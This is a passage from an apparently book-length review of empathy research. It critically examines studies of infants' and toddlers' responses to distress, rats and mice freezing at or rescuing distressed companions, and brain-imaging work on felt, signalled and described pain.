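In one experiment, adults rated the unpleasantness of 75 sounds from 0 to 9. A knife scraping on a bottle was the worst, at 8.1, and a baby's cry came 25th, at 5.9. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) argue in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* that newborns may be reacting to the sound of a cry rather than the emotion it expresses.

This is a good objection to calling newborns empathic, but a weaker one to the idea of an innate detector, whose only input is the sound. The case for a detector depends on whether a cry affects newborns more than any other harsh noise would.

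Two teams have compared crying with other noises in older children, with different results. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* (2019), Ruffman, Then and colleagues showed 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults one-minute videos of babies crying, laughing and babbling. A fourth video showed a baby with a neutral expression and played white noise that had similar changes in pitch and the same average loudness. Adults looked less happy during the crying than during the noise. Toddlers looked the same during both, although the laughing babies cheered them up. Ruffman and colleagues conclude that the toddlers were reacting to an unpleasant sound.

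However, the toddlers barely reacted to either video. On a sadness scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), they averaged 1.05 for both the crying and the noise. Reactions this weak can't differ by much. The study mainly shows that a minute of crying on a screen doesn't upset most two-year-olds.

Vreden and colleagues tested 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in a Ugandan city, a rural part of Uganda and the north-east of England. Each infant heard a minute of crying, and also a minute of laughter, babbling or a siren. The researchers had edited the siren to match the crying's changes in loudness. On a scale from 0 to 3, the infants' distress was 0.16 points higher for crying than for the siren, with no detectable difference between the three places. A thermal camera measured the temperature of each infant's nose tip, which changes when a person is aroused. It changed by about a quarter of a degree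 more for crying than for the siren. But it changed about as much for laughter as for crying, so this measure can't distinguish distress from excitement.

These results make it unlikely that ten-month-olds hear a cry as just another harsh noise. However, the difference in distress is small, and the siren may still have differed from a cry in pitch or timbre. The infants also had most of a year to learn what crying means, so the results don't settle the objection about newborns.

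### Fearful faces and dropped pens

Infants begin to pay special attention to fearful faces at around seven months, much later than they begin to cry at other babies' cries. They respond mainly to the wide-open eyes, which show a lot of white. An innate detector could easily pick up this pattern, and the response could appear late because the circuit matures late. But it could also come from half a year of looking at faces.

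Grossmann, Missana and Krol (2018), in *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*, tested whether this attention predicts helping. At seven months, 64 infants saw pairs of photographs, each pair for 15 seconds. Each pair showed one woman, with a neutral expression in one photograph and a fearful, angry or happy expression in the other. An eye tracker recorded the length of the infant's first look at the emotional face and how the infant divided their total looking time between the two faces. At 14 months, the same children had six chances to help an experimenter who had dropped a pen or couldn't reach a paper ball. They helped 1.83 times on average, and 24 never helped.

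The children who helped most had taken a longer first look at the fearful faces but had spent a smaller share of the 15 seconds looking at them. The first look accounted for 13% of the variation in helping, the share of looking time for 16%, and the two together for 28%. Attention to happy and angry faces did not predict helping. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that helpful infants react strongly to fear and then calm down enough to act, which fits Hoffman's idea of egoistic drift.

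Predicting so much from a few looks at photographs seven months earlier is impressive, but with only about 60 infants, the figure is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. The hypothesis was also loose, because Grossmann and colleagues expected "responsiveness" to fear to predict helping, and several other combinations of long and short looks would also have counted as responsiveness. Grossmann later proposed that humans are unusually fearful and unusually sensitive to each other's fear. *Are we really fearful apes, and are fearful apes more prosocial?*, a commentary on that proposal, argues that the wider research doesn't yet support it.

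A bigger limitation is that the experimenter with the pen wasn't suffering. She reached for it, looked at the child and eventually said "Oh, my pen!" A child could hand it back because they understood what she wanted or enjoyed the game, without feeling any concern for her. The study links sensitivity to one distress cue with a general willingness to help, but doesn't show that the first causes the second. It also couldn't test Blair's account of learning in the amygdala, because the researchers measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which reaches only the cortex.

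### A cube under attack

In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* (Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues, 2013), 20 ten-month-olds watched a cartoon without cries or faces, in which one shape chased another, hit it seven times and finally crushed it. One shape was a blue ball and the other a yellow cube, and which one attacked varied between infants. An experimenter who didn't know which shape had been the attacker then held out a real ball and a real cube, and 16 of the 20 infants reached for the victim. Another 20 infants saw the shapes move in the same way without touching, and only nine chose the shape that had moved like the victim.

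To check whether the infants were just avoiding the attacker, Kanakogi and colleagues added a red cylinder that moved on its own. Ten of 12 infants preferred the victim to the cylinder, and ten of another 12 preferred the cylinder to the attacker. This suggests that victims do attract infants, but the groups were so small that if one infant had reached for the cylinder instead of the victim, the preference for the victim would no longer have been statistically significant.

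Kanakogi and colleagues are cautious about calling this sympathy. The infants reached for a toy, but they showed no clear concern, didn't try to comfort the victim, and looked at its picture no longer than at the attacker's.

The cartoon contained no distress cue, but an innate detector might still have responded to the shapes' movements. Both shapes started moving by themselves, and one pursued the other. Carruthers's inborn agent system relies on signs like these, and it could perhaps also register a chase or a blow. Alternatively, the infants may have learned that hitting is bad by being hit or by watching their siblings, and the results fit both explanations.

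### Concern for someone who shows nothing

In *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), 64 toddlers, half aged about 18 months and half about 25 months, saw a human victim who kept a blank face. An experimenter showed off her necklace and belt, drew a picture and made a clay bird, and was plainly delighted with each. For half the children, a second experimenter then took the necklace and belt, tore up the picture and broke the bird. For the other half, the second experimenter did the same things to a spare necklace and belt, a blank sheet of paper and a spare lump of clay. The owner watched in silence in both versions. A coder who didn't know which version each child had seen checked a quarter of the sessions and judged the owner's face neutral in 62 of 64 ratings.

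When the woman was the victim, 13 of 32 children gave her at least one concerned look, with furrowed or raised brows and sad or worried eyes, compared with 4 of 32 when she wasn't. A few minutes later, she let go of her helium balloon and became visibly and audibly sad. Of the 32 children who had seen her harmed, 21 helped, for instance by giving her one of their own balloons, patting her or suggesting a ladder, compared with 12 of the 32 in the other group.

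Both groups saw the woman show the same sadness when she lost the balloon, so the difference in helping must have come from the earlier scenes, in which she gave no distress cues.

Toddlers' concern did not disappear when the distress cue was absent, as it should have if it depended on the cue. About 40% of the children looked concerned, which is similar to the proportion in studies where the victim is openly upset. Children also do not always respond when a cue is present. In the classrooms described in *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, children under three mostly seemed indifferent when a classmate cried. Some of the three- to six-year-olds tested by Bullinger and colleagues also stayed uninvolved.

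There are two main doubts about the study by Vaish and colleagues. First, the woman who did the harm spoke and moved a little aggressively but was gentler in the harmless version, and a harsh voice might upset a child regardless of what happens to the victim. Second, a furrowed brow can express puzzlement, as Ruffman and colleagues note about such ratings in general, and it is puzzling to see an adult tear up someone else's drawing. Children also looked at the victim more often when she was harmed, which gave them more chances to look concerned. Concerned looks made up 16% of their looks at her in the harmful scenes and 6% in the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

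The children's later helping largely resolves these doubts. Puzzled children have no obvious reason to give away a balloon. Upset children might, if the earlier scenes had made them more sensitive to the woman's sadness. But the children who had shown more concern for her also tended to respond more helpfully, even when the researchers stopped counting distress as a response. The correlation was weak (0.24). The experiment is still good evidence that a toddler can become concerned because of what has happened to someone, without hearing a cry or seeing a pained face.

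### What the toddlers already knew

The experiment can't show where that concern came from. A two-year-old in day care has often seen one child snatch another's toy and heard the second child cry. Such experiences could extend an innate reaction from crying to the idea of losing something. But she has also had toys snatched from her, which would be enough for Hoffman's direct association or for Millidge's spillover. Adults have probably scolded her for snatching too, so she may have learned that it is wrong. Most of the toddlers had presumably had all of these experiences.

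Vaish and colleagues think the children mainly worked out how the victim felt by putting themselves in her place, with some help from memories of similar events. Either way, they needed to understand what had happened. A few 14-month-olds in a pilot study didn't fully grasp the scenes. The researchers also doubt that a toddler would feel sorry for a man who failed to get a job.

Comparing toddlers with and without siblings wouldn't show whether hearing other children cry leads to concern for unseen suffering. Toddlers with siblings hear more crying over stolen toys, but they also lose more toys and are scolded more.

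The four scenes also provide a small test of extinction. The victim never reacted, so each scene gave the children a chance to learn that no distress would follow. The proportion of looks that were concerned stayed between 16% and 19% throughout, but this is weak evidence against extinction. With the learning rate used earlier for the girl and her brother, the response would still have had 73% of its original strength in the fourth scene. A decline of that size would have been hard to detect because only 13 children showed any concern.

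### Helping because adults expect it

Ruffman and colleagues suggest that toddlers might help because adults praise them for it. Toddlers are more likely to help when their parents talk about emotions, encourage helping and stress kindness. That supports a role for norms, although talk about emotions, like Hoffman's induction, may also draw the child's attention to suffering.

Other experiments suggest that praise is unlikely to explain all early helping. According to Jensen and colleagues, young children help whether or not a parent is there to encourage them, and rewarding them with objects makes them help less. Researchers have also measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils stayed wider when nobody helped than when somebody did, and it made little difference whether the helper was the child or another person. If the children had only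 wanted credit, it should have mattered to them who helped. Ruffman and colleagues reply that pupils also widen with surprise, and that children may expect adults to help each other.

Between the ages of three and six, how children see themselves may also matter. Bullinger and colleagues found that the children who comforted the experimenter thought of themselves as kinder and more helpful than the uninvolved children did. Those who gave comfort may have done so to live up to that view, or they may have formed it because they often help.

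### Victims who aren't in the room

In all these experiments the victim was in front of the child or on a screen. Jensen and colleagues say that children get better at responding to an absent victim as they learn more about the world and about other minds.

Story tasks come closer to the famine donor's situation. An experimenter tells a child about someone in an upsetting situation, sometimes with pictures, and asks how that person feels or how the child feels. Children can pass some versions from about age three. But a child can say that a character is sad without being concerned, and she gives up nothing by answering. In a better test, the experimenter would describe, in a calm voice, a child who has been hurt in another building, and let the listener privately give up something she wanted to keep.

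Because every child has already heard a great deal of crying, experimenters could also invent a mishap that no child has met before, such as a puppet losing a made-up object that it needs. Half the children would see the puppet cry, and the rest would hear a calm explanation of why the mishap was bad for the puppet. Later, all of them would hear that the same thing had happened to a puppet somewhere else. If cries train concern for unseen victims, the children who had heard the crying should give up more to help, even when both groups understood the mishap equally well.

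## Experiments with animals

Researchers can control whom a laboratory animal lives with, what it hears and whether it has ever been hurt, and then test how it responds to another's distress. They cannot control a child's experience in this way, for example by raising a child who has never heard crying. They can therefore separate the inborn and learned parts of a response much better in animals than in toddlers.

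### Cries from the wrong species

In *Deer Mothers Are Sensitive to Infant Distress Vocalizations of Diverse Mammalian Species* (2014), Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede report that mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers approached a loudspeaker playing recorded cries of young marmots, seals, cats, bats and humans. The mothers approached only if the pitch was in the range in which deer respond to fawns, either naturally or because the researchers had shifted it. Other sounds with the same pitch but a different structure did not attract them.

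According to *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response*, the cries of young animals tend to be alike across species. They are usually high and loud, with a simple rise or fall in pitch and some harshness, perhaps because infants have little control over their vocal folds. The paper also describes "rejection markers", features that lead a listener to ignore a call, such as a pitch far outside the species' own range. A detector that responded to this general pattern, but only within certain limits on pitch, would produce the deer's behavior. Its mistakes would do the animal little harm, like the false alarms in Nesse's smoke detector principle.

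The deer were already mothers, so they could have learned the pattern from their own fawns and generalized it to similar sounds. Whether innate or learned, the response depends on the sound's structure and not on knowing who is suffering, since the sounds came from a loudspeaker.

### What living with pups changes

Mouse pups that stray from the nest make ultrasonic calls, and their mothers carry them back. Virgin females mostly don't, but they start to after living with a mother and her litter for a few days. In *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior*, Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues (2020) studied the gaps between syllables in these calls. Calls with gaps of 75 to 375 milliseconds led mice to retrieve pups. In virgins that had never lived with pups, the auditory cortex responded only to the most common gaps within that range, and the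 virgins themselves were more sensitive to these typical calls. After they had lived with a litter, their neurons responded to the whole range. When the researchers played artificial calls during the stay, both the neurons and the behaviour shifted to match those calls.

This looks like a narrow inborn template that experience broadens and can even redirect. But every virgin mouse grew up with littermates, so some of the tuning could date from her infancy.

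Accounts of the work differ on how much virgin females do by instinct. A summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, describes females that had never had pups instinctively hurrying to fetch crying ones. Schiavo and colleagues write that such females do not recognize what the calls mean. Individual differences may explain part of the conflict, because some virgins retrieve pups without training. In any case, an animal's brain can be tuned to a call before the animal reliably responds to it.

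Learning to fetch pups may not make their calls attractive. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (McRae, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of female mice: untrained virgins that retrieved fewer than 10% of pups, trained virgins that had lived with a litter for three to six days and retrieved at least 70%, and mothers that had weaned two litters. Each mouse spent two minutes in an arena with one speaker playing pup calls and another playing white noise. Unlike earlier experiments of this kind, this one kept the smell of pups out of the arena. Mothers spent more time at the speaker playing the calls. The trained virgins showed no preference, although they fetched real pups as fast as the mothers did.

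The virgins may have learned to respond to a whole pup, with its smell and warmth, rather than to a call alone. If so, living with pups made their behaviour depend on more cues rather than fewer. McRae and colleagues call the mothers' behaviour innate, but the mothers had also spent far longer with pups than the virgins had, so they too could have learned their preference for the calls. This preference was also short-lived, and disappeared when the test lasted ten minutes.

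### Rats that have to be hurt first

Adult rats in distress give long calls at about 22 kHz, too high for people to hear. If rats have any inborn distress cue in sound, it should be this call. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested it on male cagemates in *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*. One rat in each pair, the sender, learned to fear a tone after hearing it paired with a shock ten times. The next day the researchers put both rats in a new chamber and played the tone for eight minutes, and the sender froze and called.

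Partners that had never received a shock kept exploring when the sender froze, and some stepped over it or tried to burrow under it. Partners that had received three shocks the day before, alone and in a different chamber, froze as well. They did not freeze at the tone if the sender was calm. Each group had eight pairs. In further pairs, Kim and colleagues destroyed the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the forebrain, and the previously shocked partners no longer froze. They must have been reacting mainly to what they heard.

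In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011) got a similar result with females. A witness could see, hear and smell her cagemate through a perforated screen as the cagemate received five shocks. Witnesses that had previously been shocked themselves froze, and the others hardly did. Each group had 11 to 15 rats. But when the researchers played recordings of the 22-kHz calls alone, even experienced rats froze no more than they did to a lower-pitched copy. In a pilot test with the full recording, which included audible sounds, experienced rats froze more than inexperienced ones.

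The two teams therefore agree about experience but disagree about the call. *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats* reports that fear passed from one rat to another although most of the rats made no 22-kHz calls. Among the ten that did, longer calling went with more freezing by the observer the next day (a correlation of 0.69).

Animals don't always need to have felt pain themselves to respond to another's. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice* reports that mice froze at another's shocks only if they had received similar shocks a day earlier. But it also cites an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which inexperienced mice froze, and suggests this was because Jeon's shocks were stronger, longer and closer together. According to *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* (Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues, 2023), inexperienced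 animals seem to rely mostly on sight, and shocked ones become more sensitive to sound. Animals may therefore have some unlearned response to the sight of extreme distress. But Atsak and colleagues point out that no laboratory rat is completely inexperienced, since it has been grabbed by strangers and perhaps flown overseas.

Kim and colleagues suggest that rats learn to fear distress calls by hearing their own. In their account, a shocked rat hears itself call while it is afraid, and from then on the sound brings back the fear, whichever rat makes it. Heyes explains the contagious crying of newborn babies in the same way. To test the idea, Kim and colleagues temporarily inactivated the part of the thalamus that relays sound while rats received shocks. The rats froze and called normally during the shocks, but the next day, with their hearing restored, they froze much less in response to a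 partner's fear.

However, Packheiser and colleagues cite an experiment that conflicts with this evidence. Rats that surgery had left unable to call during their own shocks still reacted to recorded calls later. The simplest rival explanation is *sensitization*, meaning that shocks make an animal jumpier about everything. Packheiser and colleagues tried to distinguish learning from sensitization using squeaks, which all 19 of their shocked rats gave during every shock and at no other time. Those rats later froze about as much to a scrambled squeak as to a real one, which suggests sensitization. But they gave more 22-kHz calls to the real squeaks, which suggests learning.

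In two further experiments, the researchers used a laser or a weak shock to hurt rats too mildly to make them squeak. They played a recorded squeak at the same moment for one group and at another time for the other. The timing made no difference. Packheiser and colleagues don't consider this evidence against self-conditioning, because pain that mild didn't produce the full effect of a normal shock in either group.

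Whatever the mechanism, these results fit badly with a theory in which the sound of another's distress is innately unpleasant and drives learning, as a victim's fear does in Blair's account. They fit better with Hoffman's conditioning, or with the views of Millidge and Byrnes, which both start from what an individual has itself felt. The same point can be tested in people born unable to feel pain.

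However, a rat that freezes when its partner is shocked isn't necessarily concerned for the partner. It may simply take a sound that once accompanied its own shocks as a sign of danger. In Atsak's study, experienced witnesses spent more time than the others on the side of the chamber near the shocked rat, which suggests they weren't worried only about themselves, unless fear makes rats want company. But shocked rats froze more with an experienced witness than with an inexperienced one.

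### Opening the door

Besides freezing, rats can learn to free a trapped cagemate. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011), a free rat spent a session each day in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube, whose door opened only from outside. The free rat received no training, but an experimenter opened the door halfway if the rat hadn't opened it by a set time. After 12 days, 23 of the 30 free rats, including all six females, were regularly freeing their cagemates. In the control conditions, the tube held a toy rat or was empty, in some cases with a cagemate loose behind a screen. Only five of the 40 rats in these conditions learned to open the door.

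The rats took about a week to learn to open the door. At first they froze in surprise when it fell over. Later they opened it within minutes, always in the same way, and didn't flinch.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave some rats two tubes to open, one holding a trapped cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes equally fast, and the freed cagemate ate 1.5 chips on average. The researchers conclude that rats value freeing a companion about as much as chocolate. But the rats could open both tubes, so they didn't have to choose between them.

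The free rat's motive is harder to establish. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that empathy appears to motivate it, but they accept that nobody can prove the motive of an animal that can't speak. They think the simplest explanation is that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves open whether they care about the other rat. They doubt that the rats just wanted to silence alarm calls, because only about 15% of the sound samples contained any. But the figure was 20% to 27% for males in the first three days, when most were still learning, so the calls might have mattered more then.

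In the 2014 paper *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Alan Silberberg and colleagues proposed that rats may open the door because doing so gives them company. The control with a loose cagemate doesn't rule this out, because opening the empty tube didn't bring the two rats together.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule out social contact as the motive by altering the tube so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate through about four weeks of testing. When the tube was empty, they eventually stopped. But all nine had first spent 12 days learning the task in the original arena, where opening the door did bring a companion, so they may have started opening it for company. The researchers had dropped three other rats that failed to learn the task.

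Chen, Han and Yin (2023), in *Why help others?*, describe a better test. A rat could pull a chain to release another from a pool of water into a dry compartment where the two could not meet. Rats pulled the chain sooner as the sessions went on, but took longer when the wet compartment was empty or held a toy. Desire for contact therefore can't explain all such helping, although it may well contribute to helping in the version with the tube. Rats helped much less when the chain was harder to work.

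Rats may still open the tube to relieve their own distress. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some free rats could retreat into a dark compartment, and these rats took longer to open the tube. Retreating may have relieved their distress without their having to open it. But rats like dark places anyway, so the compartment may also have simply distracted them.

Previous suffering seems to affect helping as it affects freezing. In an earlier version of the pool experiment, rats that had been in the water themselves were quicker to learn to release others. But those rats had also been on the other side of the door, so they might have learned something about how it worked.

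### Whom rats free

Familiarity affects whether a rat helps, and researchers can control familiarity from birth. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues repeated the tube experiment with two strains, the white Sprague-Dawley and the black-and-white Long-Evans. The free rat was always a white male. When the trapped rat was a stranger, the researchers used a different one each day.

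| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| A black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| White rats only | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks, then a white one | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| A black-and-white foster family from birth | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
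| A black-and-white foster family from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

Altogether, 34 of the 47 rats tested with a familiar strain learned to open the door, compared with five of the 24 tested with an unfamiliar strain. Knowing the individual rat made no difference. After two weeks with one black-and-white rat, white rats helped others of that strain, so they had generalized from one companion to strangers that looked or smelled like him.

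The fostered white rats are the most striking group because they mostly ignored their own kind. Living with its own smell all its life is evidently not enough to make a white rat help other white rats. This group is also the weakest part of the evidence. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report that the difference between five of eight and one of eight is statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a 12% probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. Fostered rats were also more anxious than others and slower to start opening doors, and the experiment had no comparison group of white rats fostered by white mothers. However, the only fostered rat that freed white strangers was also the only one that had been with other white pups after its eyes opened, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

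Trapped rats gave about as many alarm calls whether or not the free rat knew their strain, but the free rat's response to this distress cue depended on its experience. This resembles Byrnes's friend-or-enemy value, especially since rats that didn't open the door fought more with the trapped rat once it was out. After the door opened in each session, both rats stayed in the arena for the rest of the hour. Rats still didn't free strangers of an unfamiliar strain after 12 days of these meetings, but living together did change the value enough for them to free rats of that strain.

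A later experiment, *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, found the same pattern: six of eight rats freed a cagemate of their own strain, and none of eight freed strangers of the other strain. But *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review, counts seven studies of strain or familiarity, and only four found that it mattered. The review also reports that adolescent rats treat both strains alike and that the bias appears in adulthood. This fits poorly with the idea that rats must learn to help each new kind of rat. Young rats may start out willing to help almost any rat and become more selective as they age, but stay willing to help strains they have shared a nest with.

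### Companions who give no sign

In all of these experiments the victim was awake and could struggle, call or give off the smell of fear. Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 studied mice whose companions could do none of these things. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, by Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues, describes mice that first sniffed and groomed an unconscious partner, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They started biting and pulling only after the partner had been motionless for some time, and stopped when it began to move again. This behavior was more common between mice that knew each other, and it helped open the partner's airway and wake it sooner.

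In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Fangmiao Sun, Ye Emily Wu and Weizhe Hong also found that intense grooming helped unresponsive mice recover faster. Mice treated an unresponsive companion differently from one that was awake and stressed, and activity in their medial amygdala, a brain region that processes social smells among other things, differed too.

These mice are a little like the toddlers who showed concern for a woman with a blank face, because they acted without a distress cue. Yet the toddlers had to understand what losing a necklace means, while a mouse may need only to register that a body smells like a companion and doesn't move. An innate detector could do that as easily as it could pick up a cry. A useful result also doesn't prove a helpful motive, because a mouse that wants a playmate to respond might bite harder and harder until it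 does. Nobody credits ants with empathy, yet some carry home nestmates injured in raids on termites and tend their wounds, under the control of chemical signals (Williams, 2023, in *Pain*).

### Always within reach of the senses

An unconscious mouse is still right in front of its companion. In the rat experiments, the tube was clear and full of holes, so the free rat could see, hear, smell and touch the trapped one. The closest these experiments came to an absent victim was an empty tube, which rats stopped opening even after finding a cagemate in it day after day. This doesn't show that they would have ignored a cagemate trapped elsewhere, because the experimenters gave them no way of knowing about one.

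Williams gives an evolutionary reason to expect little from such a test. Care for other adults probably evolved from parents' care for their young, which doesn't require taking anyone's perspective and usually happens at close range. Facial expressions of pain, which researchers have described in mice, rats, sheep, horses and other mammals, are visible only to those nearby. Targeted help between adult animals appears to be rare even when the victim is in full view, or people rarely notice it.

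Researchers could still give a rat something like a report. A light might come on whenever a cagemate was shut in a tube in another room, where the rat could not hear or smell it, and a lever might release the cagemate. If the rat kept pressing the lever for weeks without ever meeting the cagemate afterwards, it would be acting for a victim it could not perceive. But it would first have to learn what the light meant from occasions when it could perceive the cagemate in the tube. By contrast, a person can be upset the first time she reads a sentence about strangers in a country she has never visited.

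## Brain imaging of responses to seen, signalled and described pain

An experimenter can tell a person what a signal means, whereas a rat would have to learn it from experience. In 2004 the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues did this with women in a brain scanner. Sometimes a woman received a painful shock, and at other times a signal indicated that her partner, in the same room, was getting one. The signal was abstract, so she had no pained face or cry to react to.

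The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Two regions responded both to the woman's own shocks and to the signal about her partner: the anterior insula, in a fold deep in the side of the brain, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the hemispheres meet. Both responded more in women who scored higher for empathy. Areas that register where a pain is and what it feels like responded only to the woman's own shocks. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

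No innate detector for distress could recognise an abstract signal, so the women must have responded to what it meant. That makes the experiment more relevant to unseen victims than the experiments with rats in tubes, although the victim was a loved one a few feet away. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* points out that participants in experiments of this kind usually receive the same shocks themselves. If a red arrow signals a painful shock for either person, a participant repeatedly sees red before her own pain. Red might then upset her whoever the arrow points to, much as the sound of a partner's distress made previously shocked rats freeze.

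People may also respond to a signal of someone else's pain simply because it is important. Wu, Kirmse and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy, Pain and Attention*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 couples. Symbols for a partner's upcoming pain produced responses similar in timing and location to those produced by symbols for the participant's own. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both kinds of symbol capture attention, which a symbol could do without making the participant feel pain.

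Lamm, Decety and Singer (2011), in *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks*, combined brain maps from nine fMRI studies and published coordinates from 32. The anterior insula and the cingulate cortex responded consistently to other people's pain. Activity in other areas depended on how participants learned of the pain. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that pictures of injured body parts activated areas for bodily sensation much more than abstract signals did. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, summarising the same analysis, reports that signals instead engaged a network for working out what other people think and feel.

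### Stories about strangers

Written stories avoid the problem of the red arrow, because the experimenters never pair the words with shocks to the reader. Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe (2012), in *Distinct roles of the ‘Shared Pain’ and ‘Theory of Mind’ networks*, scanned 41 people as they read 72 stories of about 47 words each. In one, Joe slides in for the ball during a soccer game and breaks his ankle. Other participants read a version in which he gets the ball and dribbles away. In another story, John proposes to his girlfriend on a hike, and she either refuses or accepts. She cries in both versions, so a reader has to understand why she is crying to know whether to feel sorry for John.

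The researchers first chose which brain regions to examine by scanning 14 other people while they watched someone's hand receive painful shocks or received shocks themselves. They then measured how these regions responded to the stories. The insula on both sides responded more to stories of physical pain than to their painless versions. Stories of emotional suffering had no such effect on the left insula, but they did activate the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people use to think about other minds. Part of the cingulate responded to both kinds of story, but in the first experiment it had responded clearly to people's own shocks and not to the sight of someone else's.

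Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2013) reanalysed most of the same scans in *How We Know It Hurts*. Online volunteers had rated 96 of the stories for the main character's physical pain and emotional suffering. The more physical pain a story contained, the more active the readers' insula and cingulate were, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.47. Emotional suffering had a correlation of 0.01 with activity in the left insula and 0.38 with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Of the 17,027 *voxels*, or small blocks of brain tissue, that tracked either rating, only 41 tracked both. Because most of the scans were the same, this analysis refines the earlier result but does not replicate it. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* provides independent support, finding that stories about Polish and Arab characters in pain also activated the insula and cingulate more than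 painless stories did.

Some regions respond to an injury described in writing much as they respond to a visible one, but they respond far less to grief. In one story, a doctor tells a father that his son Zack has six months to live. The volunteers rated this story 8.7 out of 9 for emotional suffering and only 4.6 for physical pain. Participants in the scanner also judged that the characters in the emotional stories were suffering slightly more than the injured ones, so milder suffering doesn't explain the insula's weaker response. A famine report describes both hunger and bereavement, and a theory that treats all concern as an extension of the response to physical pain could not easily explain concern about the bereavement.

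The stories also bear on whether imagination can strengthen a response, as Persson and Savulescu hope. Bruneau and colleagues told half the readers to rate each character's pain and the other half to imagine how the character felt. Those who imagined had a more active left insula during every kind of story, and a more active right insula during stories of physical pain in particular. A story's vividness made less difference. Its correlation with activity in the right insula was 0.30, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

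### Same place, different pattern

Overlap on a brain scan is limited evidence that the same neurons respond to a person's own pain and to other people's. A voxel covers thousands of neurons, so one group might respond to a person's own pain and a neighbouring group to other people's. The anterior insula and cingulate are also among the most frequently active regions in brain imaging, including in studies unrelated to pain.

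In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016), Krishnan, Woo and colleagues examined patterns of activity across the whole brain. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. The same people also looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were their own. They rated the pain after each trial.

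The researchers analysed the scans with *decoders*. A decoder multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights until the score rises with the rated pain. A decoder for felt pain, taken from earlier work, scored the hottest stimulus above the mildest in all 28 people. It scored the worst photographed injuries above the mildest in only 32% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A new decoder, trained on the photographs, ranked the injuries correctly in everyone, even though it was always tested on people whose scans were not used to train it. It ranked the heat correctly in 64%, which could easily be luck. The new decoder relied on the amygdala and on regions for thinking about other minds.

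Krishnan and colleagues conclude that felt and observed pain are distinct processes, and that the overlap in the insula and cingulate has little to do with pain itself. There is strong evidence that the two patterns differ, but weaker evidence that they have nothing in common. The 64% figure represents 18 of the 28 people, and the true figure could be from about 44% to 81%. A decoder trained on the photographs using the cingulate alone couldn't reliably rank even the photographs, so its failure with heat isn't informative. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method wasn't the most sensitive one for finding shared patterns.

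*Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, found more in common between brain responses to injuries and to faces in pain than the earlier study had. Its 238 participants saw photographs of limbs being injured and of faces in pain, along with harmless versions of each. A decoder trained on brain responses to the limbs could tell painful faces from neutral ones with 69% accuracy, and one trained on responses to the faces could tell painful limbs from safe ones with 78% accuracy. The decoders did not classify other disturbing pictures as pain, but they did predict how much pain people felt from heat in a separate set of scans.

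The decoders in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain part of the conflict. Krishnan's had to distinguish more pain from less, while Zhou's learned to distinguish pain from no pain. The brain might have a common signal for the presence of pain and separate ones for how bad it is in oneself and in others. People may also differ. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, published in January 2025, trained decoders on people's own pain and tested them on the pain of others. People who say they feel pain when they see it in someone else showed less of a distinction between their own pain and other people's. That would fit Millidge's spillover theory for this group, but it doesn't explain why the distinction is sharper in most people.

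### A dummy pill and someone else's pain

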